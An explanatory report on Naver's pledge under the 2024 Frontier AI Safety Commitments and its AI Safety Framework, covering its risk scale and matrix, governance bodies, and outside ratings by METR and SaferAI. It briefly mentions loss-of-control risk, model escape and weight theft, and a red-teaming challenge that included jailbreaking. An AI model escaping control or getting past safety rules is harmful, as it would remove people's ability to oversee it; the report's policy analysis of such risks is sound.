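# Naver's Frontier AI Safety Commitments and its AI Safety Framework

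## What did Naver promise at Seoul, and how did it come to sign?

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs a search portal and develops large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. On 21 May 2024, Naver and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Commitments"), a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised that before the next summit, in France in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its AI models. Naver published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024 and a rebuilt version, ASF 2.0, on 7 July 2026.

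### Naver and its language models

Naver built its business on search and has since added online shopping, payments, web comics and a cloud division. According to Naver, its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the company has both core AI technology and services with tens of millions of users.

The AI technology in question is HyperCLOVA X, which Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Team introduced in *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), a month before the Seoul summit. The report describes two models, the larger HCX-L and the lighter HCX-S. About a third of their training data was Korean, a third was in other languages (mostly English), and a third was code. The tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes, also favors Korean. It needs fewer than half as many units for a Korean document as the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4. Businesses rent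 access through Naver's cloud platform, and the public can use a chat service. The team reported that the models reasoned better in Korean than any existing model and performed on par with proficient English-centered models on core skills. It also offered them as guidance for countries that want "sovereign" language models of their own. Naver has since built newer models, including the one that *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes.

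Before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British government had invited Naver to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ha Jung-woo, who then headed Naver's AI center, wrote on Facebook that only three Korean participants had been invited: the government, Samsung Electronics and Naver, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month*. The UK government's list of confirmed Bletchley attendees includes both companies. Neither source explains why Britain invited Naver, but the most likely reason is that the company trained its own general-purpose language models.

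### The summit and the sixteen signatories

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. It was a smaller follow-up to Bletchley, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *The AI Seoul Summit*. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual session of leaders on the first day. On the second, ministers met in person in Seoul, and South Korea hosted a parallel AI Global Forum. South Korea wanted a wider agenda than Bletchley's. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) added innovation and inclusivity to safety, and said that South Korea would set up an AI Safety Institute.

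The two governments announced the Commitments on the opening day. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), listed Naver and Samsung Electronics as the two Korean signatories. It also listed nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organizations joined later, and the UK government's official page for the Commitments lists additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

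Attending the summit and signing the Commitments were separate. LG AI Research and SK Telecom, two other Korean developers, are on the UK government's list of participants in the *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) but are not among the sixteen signatories. Inflection AI and Zhipu.ai signed but are not on the participants list.

### What the text asks of a signatory

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with the signatories' promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they must report the changes in public updates and give their reasons. The full text is available in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

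The opening also affirms existing good practices, including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), labels that help users recognize AI-generated content, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training and runs on). Eight numbered commitments follow, under three "outcomes".

| Outcome | No. | What the company undertakes |
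|---|---|---|
| It manages risk | I | Assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. |
| | II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close a model is to them. |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights. |
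| | IV | Set out what it will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold, up to abandoning the model. |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this, and contribute to emerging standards. |
| It is accountable | VI | Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, clear responsibilities and sufficient resources. |
| It is transparent | VII | Publish how it implements I–VI, except where publication would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Share further detail with trusted actors, such as its home government, as appropriate. |
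| | VIII | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do, in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework. |

All eight commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable, general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The text doesn't specify how to measure this, such as by a benchmark score or an amount of computing power, or who should make the comparison.

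This is more pressing for Naver than for OpenAI or Google. A model that matches proficient English-centered models may still fall short of the most advanced ones, and on a literal reading, a company whose models are below the frontier has nothing to assess under commitment I or halt under commitment IV. But the text places the duty to publish a framework on the listed organizations themselves, so Naver owed one by February 2025 whether or not HyperCLOVA X counted as frontier AI.

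### Thresholds and the duty to stop

Most of the eight commitments describe things a careful company might do anyway. Commitments II and IV are more demanding because together they require a company to say in advance what would make it stop.

Suppose a company decides that a model able to guide an untrained person to a working chemical weapon would pose an intolerable risk. Under commitment II, it must state that threshold, explain how it chose it, give specific examples of situations that would cross it, and monitor how close its models are to it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below it. If no safeguards can do that, commitment IV requires the company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Because this covers development as well as deployment, the company also may not train such a model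 and keep it in-house.

The text lets each company choose its own thresholds, which may rest on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other relevant factor. But it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which ought to rule out purely rhetorical ones. Companies should also define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments (South Korea's, in Naver's case) "as appropriate", and in line with relevant international agreements. On the day Naver signed, there were no shared international thresholds to align with. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations agreed the following day to start developing them, for dangers such as help with building biological and chemical weapons.

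Commitment IV therefore depends on how well a company carries out commitment II. If a company sets no threshold, or one too vague for any test to show a breach, its duty to stop never applies. In The Guardian's *TechScape* newsletter (2024), Francine Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose voluntarily what to do about it. The newsletter added that none of the summit's agreements were enforceable, or even detailed enough to show whether a company was following them.

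That second criticism is somewhat harsh, because the Commitments include one promise that anybody can check, to publish a framework by a deadline. In the UK government's release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected the Commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the same release, but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

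The Seoul commitments were not enforceable. The text describes them as voluntary and provides for no penalty, auditor or body to receive complaints. Korean law could not enforce them at the time either, because a draft "AI Basic Law" had failed to pass before the summit, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada notes in *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*. If Naver had missed the deadline, the consequence would have been damage to its reputation.

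### A second pledge on the following day

Naver also joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is easy to confuse with the Commitments. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the pledge with company representatives at the AI Global Forum on 22 May, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the "Seoul Business Pledge". The full text, *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) in "The World and Japan" Database, lists 14 original companies, six of them Korean: Naver, Samsung Electronics, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. Eight of the 14, including Naver and Samsung, had agreed to the Commitments the day before.

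The Pledge covers more topics than the Commitments but requires less of its signatories. They promise to adopt internal risk management policies, work on watermarks for AI-generated content, support startups, train specialists and offer AI services to vulnerable groups. They also "recognize" the Commitments and say they will work in line with them. The Pledge contains no thresholds, no duty to halt a model and no deadline for publishing anything. The Korea Times reported in *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) that Lee called it a voluntary commitment to responsible development and "benefit-sharing".

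The Guardian's correspondent guessed that the Pledge existed partly because the Commitments, with only two Korean signatories, had slightly underrepresented the host country's technology sector. Later in 2024, the six Korean companies reported on their progress under the Pledge at an event in South Korea, which The Asia Business Daily covered. The Pledge and the Commitments contain different promises, so a company's report under the Pledge is not evidence that it has met the Commitments.

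### How Naver came to sign

The two governments and Naver have not publicly said who approached the company about the Commitments, or when, but their statements contain partial evidence.

The UK government says in its release that the United Kingdom and South Korea "secured" the agreement of the 16 companies. In the same document, Minister Lee describes the Commitments as "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the two governments. Both descriptions suggest joint work, but they differ on who led it, and neither specifies which government dealt with which company.

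South Korea's presidential office came closest to describing an effort to persuade companies. The day before the summit, its chief of science and technology, Park Sang-wook, told reporters that the government planned to "urge companies to participate in efforts for safety", according to the Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* report. The office listed Samsung and Naver among the companies that would attend. Park was speaking of companies in general and about the upcoming summit. There was probably little left to negotiate by then, since The Guardian reported that officials had pieced together the key agreements before the summit started. His remark shows what the Korean government wanted, but it is weak evidence for how Naver came to sign.

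Lee Hae-jin, Naver's founder and global investment officer, represented the company at the leaders' session on 21 May, alongside Lee Jae-yong of Samsung, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* report names them and adds that the companies at the meeting joined the safety pledge. Every AI developer it lists is among the sixteen signatories. This overlap doesn't show whether the hosts reserved seats for companies that had agreed to sign or invited the same prominent firms to do both.

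Naver said very little about the Commitments. Naver, Samsung and Mistral AI were the only three of the 16 signatories that did not supply a statement for the British press release. Naver's own release on the summit, dated 22 May 2024, does not mention the Commitments. It focuses on Lee Hae-jin's argument that safety depends on having many AI models. Lee said that a search engine offers a choice of results, whereas an AI system usually gives one answer, which matters most for children and teenagers. Lee argued that if a few systems came to dominate, their answers would shape how later generations understood history and culture. Lee proposed that countries have sovereign AI, with Naver's support. This concern is real but different from the severe risks that the Commitments address.

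Lee also said in that release that Naver would release an AI Safety Framework the following month, "in line with our AI Ethics Principles". The framework came out on 17 June, 27 days after the Commitments, which suggests that Naver had begun drafting it before Seoul. Naver presented it as the next step after its 2021 ethics principles and a 2022 internal ethics consultation process, and again did not mention the Commitments.

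## How does Naver's 2024 framework work?

Naver announced the framework on 17 June 2024 through Channel Tech, its technology channel. It was the first attempt of its kind in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework*.

The framework has separate procedures for two risks, loss of control and misuse. For loss of control, Naver plans to evaluate its most capable models on a schedule. For misuse, staff sort each AI system by its purpose and its need for safeguards, and the result determines whether Naver releases the system and to whom.

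### The surviving versions

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), the English PDF now on Naver's website, gives 17 June 2024 as its initial publication date. Its cover also names the NAVER AI Safety Center as the document's manager, but neither Naver's 17 June release nor its English post (2024) of 7 August mentions the center. Naver therefore almost certainly edited at least the cover later.

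The chapters on risk, evaluation and governance have the same wording in the August post and the PDF, but only the PDF has a closing chapter, "Looking Ahead", about Naver's plans. The June release mentions some of the same plans, so the chapter may come from the original Korean announcement, in which case Naver left it out of the August post.

The larger differences are between the English PDF and Naver's Korean PDF (2024). The English looks like a translation (its last page still has a Korean heading), and in several places the Korean is more cautious or makes more sense. Naver's staff presumably work from the Korean, so these differences affect how the framework operates.

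### Loss of control and misuse

Naver defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean PDF describes it more plainly as a grave risk that people will be unable to influence AI systems in the future. Both versions exclude the automation that today's AI makes possible, so replacing a call center with a chatbot would not count, even if it harmed workers.

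The English and Korean versions describe the risk differently. In the English version, Naver says it takes the risk seriously and looks for "signs of alarm". In the Korean version, it attributes the worry to society at large and adds that the risk does not rise steadily as AI improves, although some people think it could emerge once systems become advanced enough. If that is right, a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about a much more capable successor, which is a good reason to repeat the evaluation as models improve.

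The English PDF defines misuse as using AI to develop "hazardous biochemical weapons" or otherwise using it against its original purpose. This definition is wide enough to cover both a chemical attack and a student getting a customer service chatbot to write an essay. The Korean PDF adds that misuse can occur in basic and advanced systems alike, which explains why the misuse procedure has no evaluation schedule and no trigger based on a model's size.

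Naver also mentions AI's "technological limitations" but provides no procedure for them. *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (2024), a post published on 19 August, lists these limitations first among three risks. They include false statements by models, biased training data, hate speech and the use of copyrighted material. The post's examples of misuse are disinformation and scams rather than weapons.

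### The risk assessment scale

Naver's tool for loss of control is the "AI risk assessment scale", which divides AI into three classes.

| Class | What belongs in it | When Naver evaluates it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Very large AI systems | No evaluation cycle |
| Frontier AI | Systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will in the next few years | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
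| Future AI | Systems that do not exist yet | To be decided once their capabilities are clearer |

Only frontier AI has an evaluation cycle, and the framework does not assign HyperCLOVA X to a class. Naver's post of 19 August calls it both "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model. Under the frontier description, the three-month cycle applies. If Naver treated the model as only hyperscale, the scale would not require Naver to evaluate it.

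The three-month cycle is also less firm in the framework than in Naver's June press release. In the release, Naver states that it assesses frontier AI every three months. The English framework says "Our goal is to have AI systems evaluated quarterly", and the Korean version describes what Naver intends and will "generally" do. If Naver skipped a quarter, it would contradict the release but only fall short of a goal in the framework.

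The sixfold trigger needs some interpretation because performance has no natural unit. It is hard to say, for example, what would make a model six times better at summarizing a contract. Naver uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a stand-in because performance usually rises with a model's size. Compute is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not depend on which test someone chooses.

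But a model can improve a lot without six times the compute. Developers can give it better data, fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) or let it reason for longer before answering. Naver would normally not assess these improvements until the next quarterly evaluation. The framework says that language models should undergo assessment "whenever major performance improvements are made", so staff could act sooner, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as major.

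Naver probably borrowed its two numbers from Google DeepMind. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024, exactly a month before Naver's. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aims to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Naver does not cite that document, but two companies are unlikely to have chosen the same pair of figures independently.

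Google DeepMind lists dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. It then plans "early warning" tests, designed to trigger while a model is still a sixfold increase in compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the capability. If the company tests at the same interval, it should get the warning in time. Naver adopted the interval without the list of capabilities, so its scale specifies when to evaluate a model but not which result should cause alarm.

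Unlike Naver's simpler measure, effective compute also accounts for better algorithms. Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger.

### The risk assessment matrix

For misuse, Naver uses an "AI risk assessment matrix". Staff ask whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether it has a low or high need for safety guardrails, which are technical or policy measures that restrict what the system will do or who may use it. The two answers determine which of four actions Naver takes.

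| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Low risk: deploy the system and monitor it afterward | Risk identified: withhold the system until additional safety measures are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Risk identified: open the system only to authorized users | High risk: do not deploy the system |

A special purpose is one in a field where misuse could do unusual harm. The English framework gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example, but Naver cannot mean this. Under the matrix, a special-purpose system with a low need for guardrails goes to authorized users, so Naver would be supplying weapon-making tools to approved customers. The example in the Korean PDF and the June release is the development of biochemical substances. That could describe software for a pharmaceutical laboratory, for which restricted access is a reasonable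 precaution.

Staff from different teams look for risks across the system's whole life to judge the need for guardrails. The English version of the framework calls for them to "calculate the probability" of these risks, while the Korean version calls only for them to assess whether the risks could occur. Neither version gives a method for the calculation or a threshold for high probability.

Naver must also restrict the special-use capabilities of general-purpose systems, whichever column of the matrix they fall into. For example, a public chatbot may have picked up a good deal of chemistry from its training data, and Naver would have to stop it from helping anyone make a toxic agent. This requirement is more important than its place in the document suggests, because the matrix's rows sort systems by the purpose Naver built them for. That helps Naver decide who should have access, but it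 reveals little about what a determined user could do with a general chatbot.

Naver's documents are inconsistent about the bottom right cell. The framework prohibits the release of a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails, though Naver describes such cases as theoretical. In the June release, Naver describes a delay instead, saying that it withholds systems with extensive safety needs until it has reduced their risks, "regardless of their intended use". The framework is the more authoritative document, but the June release suggests that some people at Naver understood the rule less strictly.

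### An invented example

Suppose that Naver evaluates a frontier model in mid-January, which makes the next quarterly evaluation due in mid-April. In February, its engineers finish training a successor. (This case is invented, and so are its figures.)

If the successor used five times the January model's compute, it would not meet the sixfold trigger, and its evaluation for loss of control could wait until April. Naver could release it in the meantime, because the scale does not require evaluation before release. Staff could call a fivefold increase a major improvement and evaluate the model early, but the text does not require them to.

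If the successor took six times as much compute, the framework would call for an evaluation in February. But the June release refers to an increase of "more than six times", which would exclude a model that took exactly six times as much.

Staff must also choose which earlier model to use as the baseline. Suppose Naver evaluates a model in January but not its February model, which has five times the compute. A March model with five times February's compute would have 25 times that of the last model evaluated, but only five times that of its immediate predecessor. The Korean PDF describes the increase as relative to what existed before, which could mean either. Comparing each model with the last one evaluated is the sensible reading, because otherwise a series of fivefold increases would never set off the trigger.

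The February model also has to go through the matrix, where its compute makes no difference. If Naver wants to release it as a general chatbot, the model belongs in the top row, and staff test it to judge its need for guardrails. If the need is low, Naver restricts the model's special-use capabilities, releases it and monitors it. If testers get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, staff would presumably rate the need as high, in which case Naver withholds it. Engineers then retrain the model and add a filter, and the testers try again. Naver may release the chatbot once staff judge that they have "sufficiently mitigated" the risks. The framework does not specify how many attacks must fail before staff can make that judgment, or whether the people who built the filter may also judge it.

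If Naver adapted the same model into a tool that proposes new compounds for chemists, the model would move to the bottom row, which covers special-purpose systems. With a low need for guardrails, it would be available only to authorized users. The Korean PDF refers to users with special qualifications, which is stricter because a company can authorize anyone it likes. Neither version lists the qualifications or explains how Naver would check them.

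The chemistry tool stays unreleased because its need for guardrails is high. The framework does not address whether added safeguards could reduce that need from high to low, which would move the tool into the authorized users' cell, but the June release suggests that they could.

The matrix sets out what to do with a "high" rating, but each team has to decide what counts as "high." Two careful teams could therefore follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

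### Who makes the decisions

Three bodies at Naver handle AI risks in turn. The Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss the risks of AI systems at the working level. A risk management working group then decides which issues to raise with the board. The board, or its risk management committee, makes the final decision.

The Future AI Center was about six months old when the framework came out. Naver set it up on 1 January 2024, directly under chief executive Choi Soo-yeon, as The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon* reported. Ha Jung-woo led its team of about 100. This structure gave safety staff direct access to the chief executive. However, the newspaper describes the center's job as both advancing AI technology and making it safer, so the people who first assessed a model's risks may have had an interest in the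 model's success.

The risk management committee is more independent. Naver's integrated report for 2024 (2025) lists its members as three outside directors: Rho Hyeok-joon, a law professor who chairs it; Byun Jae-sang, a former insurance chief executive; and Samuel Rhee, an investment manager. The list dates from 2025, so the membership may have been different when the framework came out. None of their published biographies mentions work on AI. They would depend on the working group to bring problems to them and on staff to explain a model's dangers. The framework does not list which decisions must reach the board, so staff might send a "do not deploy" rating to the board or settle it themselves.

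It is also unclear how much of this chain was operating in June 2024. The English version of the framework describes it in the present tense, but in the Korean version, Naver says it is still putting the structure in place. In "Looking Ahead", Naver promises to make the structure more concrete and to build the framework into CHEC, its existing ethics consultation process.

### Korean datasets and the case for sovereign AI

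Naver's most concrete examples of safety work are three Korean-language datasets, which it says it applies to HyperCLOVA X. SQuARe pairs sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. KoSBi covers social bias in Korean text, and KoBBQ adapts an American test of bias in question answering. According to the Korean PDF, Naver and its partners built some of their data from scratch and reworked existing benchmarks that reflected British and American culture. Naver has released part of this work for public use.

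Korean datasets are useful because a test of prejudice written for the United States will miss stereotypes that matter in Korea, such as those about a person's home region. But the datasets cover bias and sensitive topics, which fall under "technological limitations", the risk for which the framework has no procedure. They cannot be used to test whether HyperCLOVA X would help someone make a weapon, or to assess the risk of loss of control.

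The framework's example of outside testing, a Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge held in April 2024, has a similar emphasis. Participants attacked language models in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, illegal content, and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). They got models to produce biased and otherwise harmful answers. Naver calls the event "our first" in the English version and says in the Korean version that it held the event with government agencies and other AI companies. Of the seven areas, cyberattacks come closest to the severe risks the Commitments address. Some weapons requests might count as illegal content, but Naver reports no results for cyberattacks or weapons requests.

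Naver also has an in-house red team, which regularly tests HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, according to the company's post of 19 August. Naver names five of them: hate speech, violence, biased information, factual inaccuracies and copyright infringement.

Naver emphasizes local content because it believes that culture, geopolitics and local understanding affect an AI system's safety as well as its performance. Choi said in the June release that HyperCLOVA X had proven this. What offends or misleads people varies between societies, so developers need local data to train a model well and local tests to find its faults. Naver therefore concludes, as Lee Hae-jin did at the summit, that countries should have sovereign AI, built with their own infrastructure and data. In "Looking Ahead", it offers to develop such systems with other countries, identifying the risks particular to each culture and building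 benchmarks to measure them.

The case for local data and tests is strong, but it gives weaker support for sovereign models, because a foreign developer could also train and test its models on Korean data, including the data Naver has released. Naver also has a commercial interest in sovereign models, since it hopes to sell its help to governments that want them.

The argument also fits bias much better than it fits the two risks Naver chose for its framework. Instructions for a nerve agent are equally dangerous in Seoul and in London. Language still matters somewhat, because a filter tested only in English may miss the same request in Korean. Naver is well placed to find such gaps, but it would need Korean-language tests for dangerous chemistry and biology, and the framework does not mention any.

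## How does the 2024 framework compare with the promise, and how have outsiders rated it?

Naver published its framework 27 days after signing the Commitments and almost eight months before the deadline, the Paris summit that opened on 10 February 2025. The framework partly meets seven of the eight commitments but sets no thresholds, so it misses the commitment on which the duty to stop depends. Two research organizations, METR and SaferAI, compared it with the frameworks of eleven other companies in December 2025, and it came near the bottom in both comparisons.

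### Who published a framework

Naver did not mention the Commitments when it announced the framework, which leaves open whether this was the document it had promised, but outsiders have treated it as such. The SaferAI study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), counts Naver among the companies that kept their promise to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites the framework, along with those of Amazon and Google DeepMind.

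Eight other signatories did less than Naver. Four companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA) joined the original sixteen after the summit. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks what all twenty have published.

| Record in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
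| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that broke the promise, presumably because it includes IBM and Samsung. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices. Samsung, the other Korean signatory, published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on products such as phones rather than in data centers. Models small enough for a phone are unlikely to be frontier AI, so Naver is the only Korean signatory with the kind of framework the Commitments describe.

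Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies received an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, repeated the results as six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. Neither text mentions Naver's grade. Naver probably did not get an F, because it had a framework for severe risks and the number of Fs matches the number of original signatories without one.

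### The eight commitments, one by one

The table compares the 2024 framework with each commitment. The marks apply to what Naver wrote, and its practice may be better or worse.

| No. | What it requires | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life | Partly met | Naver schedules evaluations for loss of control and looks for misuse risks at every stage. It describes no tests, and a model can go on sale before its evaluation for loss of control. |
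| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Absent | Naver names two risks but no level at which either would be intolerable. |
| III | Explain the safeguards | Partly met | Naver restricts access, limits special-use capabilities and delays risky releases. It does not mention security for model weights. |
| IV | Plan for a breached threshold | Partly met | Naver withholds risky systems from release. It has no rule for halting development. |
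| V | Keep improving | Partly met | Naver builds safety datasets, monitors released systems and promises to update the framework. It has no method for checking that safeguards are still adequate. |
| VI | Assign roles and resources | Partly met | Three bodies have roles in handling risks. Naver commits no staff or money to the work. |
| VII | Be open about implementation | Partly met | Naver published its procedures. It does not promise to publish evaluation results or share them with the South Korean government. |
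| VIII | Explain the role of outsiders | Partly met | Naver describes work with universities and a red-teaming event. It does not explain whether outsiders review the framework or Naver's adherence to it. |

Some of these gaps would have been easy to close. Under Commitment VIII, companies agree to explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so Naver could have met it in full by adding that nobody outside the company checks its adherence. Instead, Naver lists partnerships with Seoul National University and KAIST, a leading technical university, and mentions feedback from users. It also plans to work with AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. None of this cooperation is a check on Naver.

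The missing thresholds are a bigger problem because commitments III and IV both depend on them. Naver has safeguards and a plan for withholding systems, but no thresholds to measure them against. The "partly met" marks for III and IV are therefore somewhat generous.

### Could the matrix count as a threshold?

Naver arguably deserves a less harsh rating on commitment II. Thresholds do not have to be based on a model's capabilities, so the "Do not deploy AI systems" cell in Naver's risk assessment matrix could count as one.

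But nobody can test whether a system belongs in that cell, because Naver does not define a "high" need for guardrails. Naver also does not explain how it chose the cutoff, and its one example, "biochemical weaponization", names a field without describing what a model would have to do in it. The matrix covers only misuse, so it could not provide a threshold for loss of control.

Other companies' thresholds show what Naver could have written. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes many of them. G42, an Emirati signatory, watches for a model that could enable someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon. Microsoft sets four risk levels for weapons of mass destruction. A model is at the lowest level if it refuses to help or gives only public information, and at the highest if, for example, it makes a known weapon significantly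 easier for a low-skilled person to develop and use.

From descriptions like these, testers know which ability to look for and in whose hands it would be dangerous. They might give biology novices a set of planning tasks, let half the novices use the model, and compare how far each group gets. According to METR, Anthropic has used "uplift trials" with novices to assess one of its Claude models. The results still require judgment, since G42 does not specify how much help counts as enabling someone.

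In Naver's favor, it published its framework quickly, before most other signatories had shown how they would interpret the Commitments, and vague thresholds are common. The Midas Project criticized them at every company it reviewed, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

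Neither consideration excuses having no thresholds. Naver already had an example to follow in Google DeepMind's list of dangerous capabilities. It could also have set provisional thresholds. Magic, which develops coding models, described "illustrative" capability levels and promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier models. Naver also had plenty of time to add thresholds before the deadline. METR's list shows later updates to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none to Naver's.

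### METR's comparison of twelve frameworks

METR's first comparison of safety frameworks came out in August 2024, two months after Naver published its own. It covered three policies, all with capability thresholds, so Naver's was evidently not among them. By December 2025, METR had extended the comparison to all twelve published frameworks. It checked each for nine common elements and found five in Naver's.

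| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 | In Naver's? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | No |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Capability elicitation (tests that draw out a model's full abilities) | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes |
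| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | Yes |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver and NVIDIA each have five, and only Cohere has fewer, with four. Three of Naver's five elements appear in every framework. The other two, conditions for halting deployment and a schedule for evaluations, are strengths that some companies lack.

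Naver's is the only framework of the twelve without any security for model weights. Its safeguards against misuse depend on controlling who uses a system and what it will do, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or access rules. It is hard to explain the omission as a difference of interpretation, since commitment III specifically mentions security for unreleased weights.

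Without capability elicitation, Naver could miss a dangerous ability even though it evaluates its models quarterly. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it a poor prompt or no suitable tools. If Naver's testers give up sooner than a determined attacker would, the attacker could find an ability they missed.

METR also compared the threats that the frameworks cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. For Naver, METR lists only loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example of misuse. Naver's definition of misuse is broad enough to include cyberattacks, but its framework includes no way to assess a model's hacking ability. Naver does address loss of control, which several other companies leave out or cover only through narrower dangers such as automated AI research.

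METR's count is limited because it gives a brief mention of an element the same credit as a detailed procedure. Naver and Anthropic both get credit for accountability, for example, although Anthropic describes its arrangements in much more detail.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues scored how thoroughly each company addressed 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally. Naver scored 10% overall and ranked eleventh of twelve, between Magic at 11% and Cohere at 8%.

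| Dimension | Naver | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 7% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 8% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 18% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| **Overall** | **10%** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** |

In risk identification, the researchers gave Naver some credit for covering loss of control and biological and chemical weapons. They gave it no credit for explaining why it left out nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, or for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. In risk analysis, they found no thresholds for loss of control and only a faint indication of one for misuse. They gave Naver 10% for its policy on pausing, because it promises to delay deployment but sets no threshold for pausing development.

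Naver also scored zero for containment, which means security against the theft or escape of a model. xAI was the only other company to score zero in this category. Naver scored zero for sharing evaluation results too, because it doesn't promise to publish them or to alert the government if a model proves dangerous.

Naver's two best marks, both 90%, were for the frequency of its evaluations and for board oversight, and both look generous. Under the study's weights, these two criteria contribute about three of Naver's ten percentage points.

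The researchers gave Naver almost full marks for how often it plans to test its models, though they wanted a clearer definition of "performance" in the sixfold trigger. They gave it zero on explaining how its tests would draw out a model's abilities, an important part of testing.

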